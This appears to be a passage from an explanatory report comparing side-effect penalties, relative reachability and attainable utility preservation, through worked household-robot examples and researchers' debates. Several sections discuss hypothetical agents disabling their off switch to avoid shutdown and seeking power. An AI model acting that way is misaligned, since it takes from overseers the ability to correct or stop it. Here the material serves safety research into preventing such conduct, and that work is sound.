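Penalizing every butterfly effect creates other bad incentives. Arbital gives the example of an agent that builds a system to control the weather so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. Building the system would have an enormous impact, but the agent would incur that penalty once and then avoid many others. Krakovna said on AXRP that it is problematic either to penalize butterfly effects or to ignore them, and that researchers lack a good definition of a butterfly effect.

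Chaos may limit how far an agent could exploit the loophole. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that in chaotic systems, even a small initial uncertainty makes some reliable predictions impossible for any intelligence. An agent that can't predict a hurricane's path a year ahead can't choose where to send it. This limits deliberate effects less in the near future, since the weather is fairly predictable for several days. An agent that can act repeatedly could also correct its course.

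Krakovna suggested another partial defense, which is to give the agent an incentive to act in ways people can understand. Suppose a robot serves Charlie apricots for breakfast, although Charlie wants biscuits, because the apricots will change how Charlie votes. Nobody could make sense of the breakfast without knowing about the plan, so the incentive would discourage it. Krakovna was unsure whether this would work. It would also do little to prevent a plan whose small action looked ordinary, such as serving biscuits to someone who likes them.

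### Limiting what the agent can perceive

The agent's limitations might make the description coarser without anyone having to decide what matters. If a robot cannot see air molecules, all their arrangements look the same to it, as they do to people, and so fall into the same macrostate. Krakovna mentioned in 2019 that this might reduce the problem of irrelevant factors.

But some things that people cannot see matter greatly to them. Krakovna gives the example of poisonous gas in a room. To a robot with only a camera, a room full of carbon monoxide looks the same as a safe one, so releasing the gas carries no penalty at that moment. The robot may later see someone collapse, but by then the stepwise baseline also includes the gas, so the penalty still doesn't apply. With the inaction baseline it might apply, but too late to prevent the harm. Krakovna therefore thought designers may not want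 to restrict an agent's perception to the human level.

Human-level perception would not hide the dust either, since anyone can see it. Limited senses miss details that are too small or too faint to detect, including some dangerous ones, but they still pick up many trivial ones. A gas detector would let the robot register the carbon monoxide, but a sensitive one might also react to frying onions and fresh paint, which would add new harmless differences to the description.

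A similar restriction could apply to the agent's ability to predict. An agent with a weak model of the world would not foresee butterfly effects, so it could not plan them or be penalized for them. Krakovna regarded this as the easiest way around the problem but noted that it would make the agent less useful, since the agent uses the same model to do its task.

Designers could instead leave the agent's senses and predictions unchanged and merge states only when calculating the penalty. The robot would see the dust well enough to sweep it, but the penalty would not depend on where the dust went. That avoids the loss of ability, but the designers would again have to decide which differences to ignore. For example, they would have to keep the detector's reading for carbon monoxide and discard its reading for onions. Krakovna thought irrelevant factors would be difficult to filter out automatically.

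## How does an attainable-utility penalty treat the same changes?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an action only if it changes how well the agent could achieve one of a list of goals. If no goal on the list depends on the dust, the robot can disturb it without penalty, even if the description distinguishes many arrangements of dust. If a goal does depend on the dust, disturbing it can incur the same penalty as breaking the vase.

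### The penalty and its scale

Turner's idea was that an action matters because of how it changes what the agent can achieve, rather than because it changes the world. Painting one car pink leaves almost every other project possible, but filling the universe with pink cars leaves very few, because it uses up the resources the others would need.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turn this idea into a formula. Besides the task, the designer gives the agent a list of auxiliary goals, each of which is a rule that assigns rewards. The penalty for an action is

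Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action, ∅ is the no-op, and i runs over the auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of goal i, meaning the total discounted reward the agent could expect from that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the same quantity if the agent does nothing for one step first. The agent doesn't pursue the auxiliary goals, but only estimates how well it could. The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that step, which is called the stepwise inaction baseline. The vertical bars remove the sign of each difference, so increases count as much as decreases.

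The size of a reward is arbitrary. Multiplying all of a goal's rewards by 100 leaves the best way to pursue it unchanged, but it would make that goal's part of the penalty 100 times larger. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals after doing nothing:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then receives

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

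where R is the task reward and λ is a weight that works like β in the earlier formula. An action that left the agent unable to achieve anything on the list would reduce its reward by exactly λ. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how strongly the designer suspects that R is wrong. The designer can also divide by the penalty for some mild action instead, and Krakovna and colleagues divide by the number of goals, which makes the penalty an average.

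The list of goals need not include the correct one. Turner and colleagues argue that damage usually interferes with many goals at once. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and a broken machine hinders production of everything it could have made. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve the listed goals may therefore also preserve its ability to do what its designers wanted.

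### Eleven goals for the room

Suppose the designer of the household robot lists eleven auxiliary goals, one for being at each of the ten positions and one for having an intact vase. Each goal is worth 1 if the robot can ever achieve it and 0 if it cannot. The robot can achieve all eleven at the start, so Scale is 11, and dividing by it is the same as averaging over the goals.

After disturbing the dust, the robot can still go to any position and keep the vase intact. None of the eleven values has changed, so the penalty is 0. Breaking the vase reduces one of the eleven values from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 1/11.

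If the designer adds "dust untouched" as a twelfth goal, disturbing the dust and breaking the vase each make one of the twelve goals unattainable, so both penalties are 1/12.

| Auxiliary goals | Penalty for disturbing the dust | Penalty for breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Ten positions | 0 | 0 |
| Ten positions, vase intact | 0 | 1/11 |
| Ten positions, dust untouched | 1/11 | 0 |
| Ten positions, vase intact, dust untouched | 1/12 | 1/12 |

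Every row uses the same formula and the same room, but with the third list, the robot avoids disturbing the dust and takes no care to avoid breaking the vase.

With the second list, AUP avoids several of the problems relative reachability had in this room. If a detour around either the dust or the vase loses the robot 1 unit of reward, any λ above 11 makes the penalty for the vase more than 1 and leaves the penalty for the dust at 0. The robot therefore spares the vase and ignores the dust, which no value of β could achieve. Describing the dust in more detail makes no difference, because none of the eleven goals depends on it.

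Breaking a vase also still adds to the penalty after the robot has disturbed the dust. Suppose the designer adds a separate goal for leaving each of ten specks untouched, bringing the total to 21 goals. If the penalty is an average, breaking the vase adds 1/21 whether or not the robot has already disturbed the specks. With Turner and colleagues' scale, the penalty for the vase rises to 1/11 once the robot has disturbed all ten specks, because it can then achieve only 11 of the 21 goals.

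The dust can still account for most of the total penalty, however. With the average, disturbing all ten specks incurs a penalty of 10/21, ten times the penalty for the vase, so the robot would accept a much longer detour to avoid the dusty patch than to avoid the vase.

Goals about dust would matter more in a design that gives the penalty priority over the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes such a design for agents that cannot observe the whole state. The penalty averages the changes in how well the agent expects to do on each auxiliary goal, such as keeping its off switch working. The design sets its weights so that no task reward can make up for a large enough change. Nayebi counts an action as safe only if it leaves a broad set of auxiliary goals essentially unaffected, but a broader set is more likely to include a goal like "dust untouched".

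### Spilled paint and a one-way closet

Turner gave a worked example when introducing AUP in 2018. An agent stands next to a square that has a bucket of red paint in it. The agent can do nothing, knock over the bucket, which paints the square, or enter a closet through a one-way door. Its task is to get the square painted. There are four auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent can achieve it: paint on the square, no paint on the square, being in the closet, and being outside it.

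If the agent does nothing, it can still achieve any of the four goals later. If it spills the paint, it can no longer achieve "no paint", so the average penalty is 1/4. If it enters the closet, it can't come out again or reach the bucket, so it loses both "outside the closet" and "paint", and the penalty is 1/2.

Turner divides these penalties by the penalty for a small reference action, which is 1/2 in the example. Spilling the paint then earns 1 for the task and loses 1/2 to the penalty, for a total of 1/2. Entering the closet earns nothing for the task and loses 1, and doing nothing earns 0. The agent therefore spills the paint and then stops.

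The entire penalty for the paint comes from the goal "no paint". If the designer leaves that goal out, the penalty is 0, because the spill doesn't affect how well the agent can achieve the other three goals. The paint is still just as permanent. The penalty for entering the closet rises to 2/3, because the agent can then no longer achieve two of the three remaining goals. With the shorter list, the agent could ruin part of someone's carpet without penalty. The original list would penalize the spill even if the painted square were a scrap of cardboard and the change were harmless.

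### A yellow wall and a rotated universe

Turner later offered two thought experiments in which reachability and attainable utility give opposite results. In one, you are in a room and have a single chance to paint part of the wall yellow, but you couldn't remove the paint in any reasonable time. You could also devastate everything around you, an option that will always be available. Turner argued that relative reachability would treat the yellow paint as the greater impact.

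In a variant of the robot's room, there is no dust, the robot can paint the wall now or never, and it can break the vase at any time. There are 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 states. If the robot does nothing now, it can still reach the 20 states in which the wall is plain. If it paints the wall, it can never reach any of those 20, so with an inaction baseline the penalty is 20/40, or 1/2. If it breaks the vase instead, it can still reach the 10 states with a plain wall and a broken vase. It loses only the other 10, so the penalty is 1/4.

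Relative reachability thus penalizes painting the wall twice as much as breaking the vase. A broken vase was already among the robot's possible futures, so breaking it leaves some of those futures open, while painting the wall removes them all. With the same eleven goals as before, the AUP penalty is 0 for painting the wall and 1/11 for breaking the vase. Turner added that even goals about the colors the agent sees would change little, because an agent that disliked yellow could look at another part of the room.

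In the other thought experiment, one choice rotates a vast and forever inaccessible shell of the universe by 180 degrees. The alternative ruins the Earth, except for what you need to survive. According to Turner, relative reachability assigns the rotation the maximum impact, because you can never again reach any state you could have reached by doing nothing. Attainable utility gives more weight to the ruin of the Earth, because you could never have done anything with the shell.

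These examples compare a state description that includes irrelevant details with a set of goals that omits them. Relative reachability would ignore the wall's color and the shell's position if the states did not record them, and AUP would penalize painting the wall if its auxiliary goals included "wall plain". Whether AUP has an advantage beyond its choice of goals remains in dispute.

### Goals and features

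Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed the examples with Turner and concluded that the difference was real but less fundamental than Turner thought. Shah agreed that AUP would usually penalize an ordinary irreversible change, such as painting a wall, much less than relative reachability would. A goal usually depends on a few aspects of the state, while relative reachability considers every state in full. Lindner and colleagues likewise describe AUP as measuring impact with value functions "instead of just counting states".

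Shah replied that relative reachability can get the same benefit from features of the state. In the robot's room, a designer could average over the ten positions and the two conditions of the vase, which makes 12 feature values, instead of over complete states. Breaking the vase makes one value unreachable, for a penalty of 1/12, and disturbing the dust makes none unreachable. If the designer adds the two conditions of the dust, there are 14 values, and disturbing the dust and breaking the vase each carry a penalty of 1/14. These results are close to AUP's, and disturbed dust no longer reduces the penalty for the vase. *Low impact agency* (2023) also treats the two measures as versions of one formula, with different goals, weights and ways of counting a difference.

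Turner objected that ordinary relative reachability needs a good description of the world and a way to judge how much differences between states matter. Turner thought AUP needs neither, because its goals can be about the agent's own observations. Krakovna's analysis supports part of this claim. A goal such as "a vase in the room" has the same value whether or not the description distinguishes green vases from blue ones, so adding colors to the description would not change the penalty. But Krakovna concluded that a version of relative reachability based on sets of states could be just as stable.

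Someone still has to choose which variables the auxiliary goals refer to. On AXRP in 2021, Daniel Filan suggested to Turner that a useful penalty for a world with an atmosphere would refer to temperature and pressure, not to the position of every molecule. Instead of either, Turner wanted auxiliary goals of the same type as the task's own objective, which will probably refer to objects. Filan then asked whether this choice of variables was the part of human values that AUP needed, and Turner agreed, at least for modest uses such as keeping a robot from breaking things.

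Choosing auxiliary goals this way would exclude goals about air molecules, but not necessarily goals about dust. A cleaning robot's task refers directly to dust, so auxiliary goals of the same type might well include some about where the dust lies.

### A theory of impact and a method for limiting it

Shah also pointed out that many of Turner's claims concern a theory of impact and not the AUP penalty. This theory, *attainable utility theory*, aims to explain why events seem important to people. According to the comments on Turner's *Attainable Utility Theory*, the theory is that people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. One reader worried that this was a tautology. Turner agreed, but replied that almost all earlier work had overlooked it and started from changes to objects or the environment.

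Turner argues from this theory that the state of the world is the wrong basis for measuring impact. An event must change something physical to matter, but many physical changes matter to nobody. The importance of an event also doesn't seem to depend on how finely a person describes the world. For example, Turner predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel the same to you even if you didn't know what anything was made of.

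Turner's other evidence comes from people who do lose their sense of what matters when they learn some physics. Someone might conclude that love cannot exist because there are only particles. Turner went through a crisis like this and remembers being unsure what was a big deal until the crisis ended. If impact were measured against one fixed description of the world, learning a new description should have made no difference. Turner argues that a person in such a crisis no longer knows whether anything is worth wanting, and so cannot tell what would help or hinder them.

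This evidence is introspective, and not everyone reports the same feelings. One commenter imagined an alien planet where joy and suffering exactly cancel out and which nobody on Earth can affect. The commenter thought that if the planet were vaporized, it would feel like a big deal even though nothing they could achieve would change. Turner said it would feel only like learning a new fact.

The theory correctly assigns zero impact to disturbing the dust if doing so makes nothing that anyone wants harder or easier to get. But this works only because the theory uses people's actual goals, which aren't available to AUP. AUP uses auxiliary goals instead, and it measures the agent's ability to achieve them rather than people's.

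On AXRP, Filan questioned why the penalty is based on the agent's abilities, since a broken vase seems bad because its owner, rather than the robot, can no longer put it on the table. Turner answered that the designer already knows the robot's possible actions, whereas it is hard to specify what a person can do. He added that if people can correct the robot and it can still do what they want, that also limits how much they can lose. He acknowledged that a robot's abilities can differ from a person's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person.

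An attainable-utility penalty can also penalize harmless changes. Suppose the robot permanently glues down a thick rug that its wheels can't cross, and so loses access to one of the ten positions. The penalty is 1/11, the same as for breaking the vase. If the owner likes the rug and can still walk to that spot, nobody is worse off.

### Penalties for being able to do more

AUP also penalizes harmless changes that increase what the agent can do. Turner and colleagues' formula counts both increases and decreases in the agent's ability to achieve various goals, although Lindner and colleagues describe AUP as penalizing any change that reduces that ability.

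Suppose one of the ten positions lies behind a door that is about to close and lock permanently. The robot jams the door open, which bends a hinge that nobody cares about. If it had done nothing, it could never have reached that position, so jamming the door raises the value of the goal of reaching it from 0 to 1. The average penalty is 1/11, again the same as for breaking the vase. Relative reachability would not penalize the extra access, but it would penalize the bent hinge if the description recorded it.

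Turner gave a more realistic example, an agent that connects to the internet. People may not regard this as important, but it greatly changes what the agent can do, so AUP penalizes it.

Turner and colleagues penalize increases in the agent's ability to achieve goals, as well as decreases, because people must be able to switch the agent off and correct it. An agent that expects to be shut down if it does nothing could disable its off switch. Doing so would increase its ability to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it.

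Turner works through such a case in a 2018 proposal. An agent can stand in any of three squares, and being in each square is an auxiliary goal. The agent believes that a person is 95 percent likely to switch it off. Disabling the switch would therefore raise its expected success at each goal by 0.95, so the average penalty is 0.95. Dividing this by a reference penalty of 0.5 gives a scaled penalty of 1.9. The task can never be worth more than 1 in this setup, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

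The same rule thus penalizes both disabling the off switch and jamming the door. Krakovna and colleagues treat this rule as a separate choice from the goals, so a designer could use AUP's goals and penalize only decreases. That would remove the penalty for jamming the door, but also the penalty for disabling the off switch.

Shah doubted that adjusting the strength of the penalty would solve this kind of problem. Shah guessed that the version of AUP Turner had in mind would prevent most interesting plans, both useful and catastrophic, and expected that weakening the penalty enough to permit the useful ones would permit catastrophic ones too.

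## Does that still hold when the auxiliary goals are random?

With random auxiliary goals, AUP gives disturbing the dust and breaking the vase the same small penalty. In the earlier example, AUP ignored the dust and protected the vase because one of its eleven goals depended on the vase and none depended on the dust. The designer had to know what the room's owner cares about to write that list of goals. Random goals don't require that knowledge, so they are a fairer test of whether AUP can be both value-agnostic and useful.

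### One goal for every state

A designer can choose goals that make AUP treat the dust exactly as relative reachability does. Suppose each of the forty states in the room has its own auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 in all others. On AXRP, Krakovna described reaching a state as a special case of satisfying a reward function. Under a few conditions, relative reachability is then a special case of AUP.

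Attainable utility adds up rewards over time, while reachability counts only the first arrival, so matching the two requires an extra condition. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.73, but a robot that went there and stayed would collect a total of about 7.3. Krakovna and colleagues remove this difference by assuming that the agent cannot reach the state again in the same run of the task. Turner and colleagues instead cap each goal's attainable utility at 1. To match relative reachability, they also use the inaction baseline and count only decreases.

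The baseline and the rule about decreases don't affect the penalty when the robot first disturbs the dust, because all the baselines are the same at that point and disturbing the dust doesn't give the robot access to any new state. If we ignore discounting, the 20 goals that require undisturbed dust fall in value from 1 to 0 and the other 20 keep their value, so the average penalty is 20/40, or 1/2. The penalty for breaking the vase is also 1/2. Both penalties match those for relative reachability.

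Krakovna and colleagues write both measures as one formula:

d(current; baseline) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current))

For relative reachability, x runs over states and V is how reachable each one is. For AUP, x runs over goals and V is the attainable utility of each. The weights w turn the sum into an average, and f either ignores increases or counts them like decreases. AUP ignored dust in the earlier example because of the list of goals, not because of anything in this formula.

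Turner's first tests of AUP, in 2018, used goals of this kind, with one goal for each arrangement of a small board. Turner stressed that AUP does not usually resemble relative reachability so closely.

### A random reward for every state

Turner and colleagues later generated their auxiliary goals at random, giving each state a reward between 0 and 1. One such goal might assign 0.31 to "robot at the door, vase intact, dust undisturbed" and 0.87 to the state that differs only in having disturbed dust. These rewards are unrelated to what anyone wants. Early experiments were still encouraging, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that even a single random goal prevented many side effects.

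This report's own calculation, given here, estimates how much such goals would protect the dust. Suppose a room has n positions and some dust that the robot can disturb but never put back, which makes 2n states. The robot can move to any position and stay there, and its discount factor is so close to 1 that travel time hardly matters. Its best plan for any goal is therefore to go to the reachable state with the highest reward and stay there, so the goal's attainable utility, measured as reward per step, is that state's reward.

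The highest of m independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, is m/(m + 1) on average. Before the robot disturbs the dust, it can choose among 2n states, and afterwards it can choose among n. The expected loss is

2n/(2n + 1) − n/(n + 1) = n / ((2n + 1)(n + 1))

| Positions (n) | Average best reward before | Average best reward after | Expected loss | Relative reachability penalty |
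|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.043 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

With many random goals, the average AUP penalty will be close to the expected loss. Dividing the penalty by Turner and colleagues' scale barely changes it, and the result is about 1/(2(n + 1)), or 0.045 for ten positions.

The loss is small because the robot can usually reach another state with nearly the same reward. Half of the time, the best state already has disturbed dust, so the robot loses nothing. The other half, it can no longer reach the best state, but it can still choose the best of the n remaining states. With a hundred states left, one of them will probably have a reward close to 1. Relative reachability counts each lost state in full, even when a good substitute remains.

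With random goals, the robot can cross a dusty floor almost without penalty, as a designer would want. But the penalty is just as small for destroying something valuable, because the calculation uses only the number of states before and after the change. If we replace the dust with a vase that the robot can break but never mend, there are again 2n states before and n afterwards, so every number in the table stays the same.

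### The vase and the dust together

In the original room, with ten positions, a vase and some dust, disturbing the dust leaves the robot 20 states to choose from instead of 40. The expected loss is 40/41 − 20/21, or about 0.023. Breaking the vase has the same expected loss, so if the two detours are equally long, no value of λ makes the robot spare the vase and ignore the dust. The same was true of β under relative reachability.

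A short list of random goals may protect one object more than the other by chance. With a single goal, the state with the highest reward is equally likely to be any of the forty. There is a one in four chance that this state has an intact vase and disturbed dust, in which case the goal protects only the vase, and the same chance that it protects only the dust. With thirty goals, the number Turner and colleagues used by default, both objects will almost certainly have some protection, but the dust is still as likely as the vase to have more.

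More dust also changes the result, but differently than under relative reachability. With ten separate specks there are 20,480 states. If the robot breaks the vase first, it can still choose among 10,240 of them, and the expected loss is about 0.00005. If it breaks the vase after disturbing all ten specks, it can choose among 10 states instead of 20, and the expected loss is 0.043, almost nine hundred times as much.

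Under relative reachability, the robot had little reason to spare the vase after disturbing the dust. With random goals, this problem arises before it disturbs the dust, because the many possible arrangements of dust offer plenty of substitutes for any state with an intact vase. A real house contains far more than ten such details, so a vase could have almost no protection at the start of a task.

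### Would random goals depend on air molecules?

Krakovna raised a related objection when Turner first proposed AUP. She thought the measure would probably give most of its weight to goals irrelevant to people, just as relative reachability might do with irrelevant states. She knew of no solution that wasn't value-laden. In the 2019 discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, she predicted that random utility functions would mostly reward particular configurations of air molecules.

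The earlier broom example shows how this could happen. Sweeping permanently moves the dust into one of 99 arrangements, so there are 2,000 states, and the dust is undisturbed in one in a hundred of them. For about 99 percent of random goals, the best state requires one particular arrangement of swept dust. If the robot's task fixes where the dust goes, sweeping reduces the number of states it can reach from 2,000 to 20, for an expected loss of 0.047. Breaking the vase reduces the number to 1,000, for an expected loss of 0.0005.

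The penalty for the sweep is about 94 times the penalty for the vase. Under relative reachability, the penalties were 0.99 for the sweep and 0.5 for the vase, so the sweep counted only about twice as much. Random goals reduce both penalties, but they reduce the vase's by a much larger factor.

Turner replied that this view of AUP was mistaken because its goals need not refer to the state of the world. In simple test environments, the agent observes the state itself, so a goal about observations is also a goal about states. Elsewhere, Turner would define the goals over what the agent's sensors receive. A camera doesn't show individual air molecules, so a goal defined over its images cannot reward one arrangement of them over another. Turner said the real-world version of AUP would not change its behavior just because the molecules were arranged differently.

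Krakovna doubted that using observations would remove the problem. She expected the agent to process raw pixels into higher-level features, and the choice of features would affect the penalty. Turner answered that the goals could be functions of actions and observations alone, without a model of objects.

Turner's reply works for air molecules that the sensors cannot detect, but a camera can see dust. If every possible image receives its own random reward, images replace states in the calculation. In a room with forty distinguishable images, the penalties for the dust and the vase are again 0.023 each.

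Turner's own example of a random goal is less erratic, since it assigns a random weight to each pixel and adds up the results over time. A speck of dust changes few pixels, so it can affect such a goal only slightly. But the size of the effect depends on how large an object looks, so a worthless poster could count for more than a wedding ring. The robot can also avoid looking at a broken vase, just as it could avoid looking at the yellow paint, so breaking the vase would have little effect on how well the robot could achieve these goals.

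### What random goals do penalize

Turner also replied that the content of the goals may not matter much. Very different goals often call for the same first steps, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, a pattern that AI safety researchers call *instrumental convergence*. Turner uses *power* to mean being in a position that makes arbitrary goals easier to achieve. If an action greatly changes the agent's power, it should also change how well the agent can achieve random goals, whatever they reward.

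The original 2018 proposal used every goal a computer could evaluate as an auxiliary goal, with less weight on goals that take longer to specify. Turner accepted that most of this weight would not fall on the complicated goals that matter to people, but he suspected that the penalty would still capture shifts in power. He and Krakovna partly agreed about what random goals would reward, but disagreed about whether this was a problem.

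The original room with forty states lends some support to Turner. If the robot jams its motors and can never leave its current state, it is left with that state's average reward of 0.5. The expected loss is 40/41 − 1/2, or 0.476, about twenty times the loss from breaking the vase. If instead the robot is certain to be switched off unless it disables its off switch, and it can achieve nothing once it is off, disabling the switch raises the average attainable utility from 0 to 0.976. The penalty is then 42 times the one for breaking the vase, provided that the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the shutdown.

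Shah thought the same argument about power would apply to a version of relative reachability that also penalized increases. It does apply in this room, but that version separates large changes in power from ordinary damage much less sharply than random goals do. Its penalty for disabling the off switch would be 1, only twice its penalty for breaking the vase.

With random auxiliary goals, the penalty gives ordinary damage very little weight. Suppose the task is worth 1 unit of reward, λ is 2, and the penalty is averaged over the goals. The robot leaves its off switch alone because disabling it would add a penalty of about 1.95. But the penalty for breaking the vase is less than 0.05, so the robot breaks it to avoid even a short detour.

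Turner also considered using a single auxiliary goal that rewards the agent for staying active. He asked whether the objection about air molecules applied to this goal, and Krakovna said it did not, because the goal is not random. But in the robot's room, neither the dust nor the vase affects whether the robot stays on, so the penalty would be 0 for both the harmless change and the harmful one.

That may be acceptable if the only aim is to stop an agent from taking power away from people, which Turner said was the point. One participant in the 2019 discussion thought AUP had settled for avoiding catastrophic side effects. If so, the participant argued, an AI system that was safe only because of AUP could not safely be used for ordinary purposes such as inventing a better widget. Filan suggested that "impact measure" was the wrong name for AUP if it did not penalize effects on the world, and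 Krakovna agreed. Turner preferred to keep the name because AUP was still meant to limit the agent's impact on people.

Turner thought random goals might be enough for very capable agents, which would understand how their abilities to achieve different goals are connected. For near-term agents, he wanted goals related to the things they should be careful with. A factory robot, for instance, might have goals about cleaning and stacking pallets.

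### Green vases and blue vases

Turner claimed that AUP is independent of the description. After talking with Shah, Krakovna worked out when that would be true. In her analysis, a description is consistent with the *true reward function* (the human reward function described earlier) if it never merges two microstates with different rewards. It may still separate states that people value equally.

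Krakovna calls a measure *representation-invariant* if it gives the same penalties under every description that meets this condition. The condition excludes descriptions such as the single macrostate, under which every penalty is 0.

Suppose the room contains a green vase and no dust, and nobody cares about the vase's color. The coarsest consistent description records which of ten positions the robot is in and whether the vase is intact, which makes 20 states. If the designer draws random goals over these 20 states, each goal gives a green vase the same reward as a blue one when the robot is in the same position. The designer can add colors to the description later without changing the goals or the penalties.

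If the description distinguishes the colors from the start, a random goal might assign 0.9 to a green vase and 0.2 to a blue one. Suppose the robot can permanently dye the vase blue, and can break it whatever its color. There are now 30 states, 10 each for a green, blue or broken vase. Dyeing the vase leaves 20 states reachable, and breaking it leaves 10. The figures below are again original to this report.

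| Measure and description | Penalty for dyeing the vase | Penalty for breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, colors merged | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability, colors separate | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Random goals drawn with colors merged | 0 | 0.043 |
| The same goals, with colors added later | 0 | 0.043 |
| Random goals drawn with colors separate | 0.015 | 0.059 |

Relative reachability changes when the designer adds colors, because each state with an intact vase becomes two. As before, using sets of states instead of single states would prevent this. Krakovna concluded that AUP and the set-based version of relative reachability are both representation-invariant if the designer defines them over the coarsest description that still distinguishes everything the true reward function distinguishes.

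This description omits the dust, so random goals defined over it penalize breaking the vase but not disturbing the dust. The goals are still random, but the description now contains information about what people value.

A value-agnostic designer cannot identify that description. Suppose two owners have identical rooms with identical green vases. One doesn't care about the color, while the other chose green to match a set of inherited plates. The robot has the same options and sees the same camera images in both rooms. The first owner needs a description that treats the colors as the same, so that the robot isn't penalized for a harmless change. The second needs one that distinguishes them, or the robot can ruin the match without penalty. Krakovna concluded more generally that without the true reward function, nobody can guarantee that the chosen description is consistent with it.

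To choose the description, the designer would only need to know which differences matter to the owners, not which outcome is better or by how much. The drawback is that a very slight preference affects the description as much as a strong one. If the second owner would pay one cent to keep the vase green, the description must still separate the colors, and random goals would penalize dyeing the vase as much as if its color were priceless.

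One participant in the 2019 discussion said that relative reachability had shown how value-laden the description needs to be, and suggested that designers might train an AI system by asking people how two scenarios differ instead of which one is better. Filan was more doubtful. He found it hard to see how an impact measure could work in the real world without a description very close to the one people use when they value different outcomes. He suspected that getting this description would take about as much human input as teaching the system what people want, in which case designers could teach it that and skip the impact measure. Filan called this an impression rather than a belief, and said he could not quite convince himself that no good method exists.

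## Can a measure that knows nothing of human values tell a worthless object from a precious one?

A value-agnostic measure can tell a worthless object from a precious one only if the two play different parts in how the world works. Otherwise, it must give the same penalty for destroying either of them. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) illustrates the difficulty with a robot that has to reach the far side of a shallow pool. At the near edge stands a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The robot's fastest route is straight through the pool, kicking the bucket in on the way.

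Whether the robot can reverse the kick depends on what people care about. If they care about the rough quantity of water, it can dip the bucket in the pool and fill it again. If they care about the exact balance of salts, restoring it will take a lot of difficult work. If they care about the molecules themselves, nobody can restore them.

Armstrong then imagines three owners. To the first, this is just a bucket of water. The second has carefully balanced the salts for an industrial purpose. The third has kept the water from an adored husband's last bath before he died. The kick is harmless to the first owner but causes the third an irreparable loss, although the two buckets may look the same and contain the same salts.

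### Why not avoid the bucket anyway?

Turner replied that an AUP agent that looked reasonably far ahead would walk around the bucket, because kicking it would affect how well the agent could achieve most goals. He saw no real risk in leaving the bucket alone. Armstrong accepted this for the pool but not as a general policy. Almost any action causes a large and irreversible loss for some conceivable goal, so an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. The robot must be free to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the contents and kicking it is useful.

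Suppose walking around the bucket loses the robot 2 units of reward. Kicking it does the first owner no harm but does the bereaved owner harm equivalent to 10 units. The robot should kick the first bucket and walk around the other. But if the penalty is the same for both buckets, the robot will treat them alike. If the penalty is above 2, it walks around both and needlessly loses 2 units at the first owner's pool. If the penalty is below 2, it kicks both, which saves 2 units at the bereaved owner's pool but destroys something worth 10, for a net loss of 8.

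A designer could choose the penalty that works better on average. If these are the only two sorts of owner, always walking around is better when more than one bucket in five is precious. But the designer then needs to know how often people treasure their buckets, which is information about human values. The losses from avoiding everything also add up when there are many objects. If a house contains sixty worthless things and avoiding each one loses 1 unit, a robot that avoids them all loses 60 units, so it does better not to start a task worth 50.

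Krakovna pointed out that if the robot had to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, its designer would choose a low weight for the penalty and the robot would run straight through. Armstrong agreed. But as with the vase and the dust, no choice of weight would make the robot treat a valuable bucket differently from a worthless one on the same errand.

Krakovna also thought the discussion of molecules had distracted people from Armstrong's main point. As she restated it, a value-agnostic measure cannot distinguish a bucket of water with sentimental value from one without. If AUP's auxiliary goals draw on human preferences, Turner and Armstrong have nothing to disagree about. If the goals don't, AUP may penalize kicking either bucket equally. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner also found it very cogent, but said there was a deeper disagreement about what an impact measure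 needs to achieve.

### Swapping the vase and the cup

Krakovna's version of the argument depends on the premise that the designer cannot guarantee a description that separates the two cases. For some objects there is a stronger argument, because even a perfect description would not help. The reconstruction below is this report's own and does not appear in the thread.

If we replace the dust in the ten-position room with a cup that the owner was about to throw away, the room still has forty states, because the cup, like the dust, is a one-way feature.

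Write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The full table of these probabilities is the room's *transition structure*. Let σ be the relabeling that swaps the words "vase" and "cup" in every state and every action. It turns "vase broken, cup intact" into "vase intact, cup broken", and "strike the vase" into "strike the cup". It leaves the robot's position, its movements and the no-op unchanged. Since the robot can do to the cup exactly what it can do to the vase,

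T(σs, σa, σs′) = T(s, a, s′)

for all states and actions. In other words, the swap leaves the transition structure as it was.

Now let D(s, a) be any penalty computed from the transition structure alone, including a baseline that follows from the no-op. Such a penalty cannot depend on the names of things, so for every state and action

D(s, a) = D(σs, σa)

At the start, both objects are intact, and swapping the words leaves this state, s₀, as it was. Therefore

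D(s₀, strike the vase) = D(s₀, strike the cup)

The proof doesn't use reachability, so it covers measures nobody has invented yet. It also holds however detailed the description is. If the description records a thousand patterns of shards for each object, the swap exchanges those too.

AUP also uses a list of goals, so it needs one more condition. The two penalties are equal if the swap leaves the list unchanged, so that every goal that depends on the vase has an equally weighted partner that depends on the cup in the same way. A list of the ten positions meets this condition, as does a list with one goal for each of the forty states. Random goals meet it on average, although a single draw may favor either object, as in the earlier calculation. A list with "vase intact" and no goal for the cup fails it, and the unequal treatment comes from the person who wrote the list.

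### Where the symmetry fails

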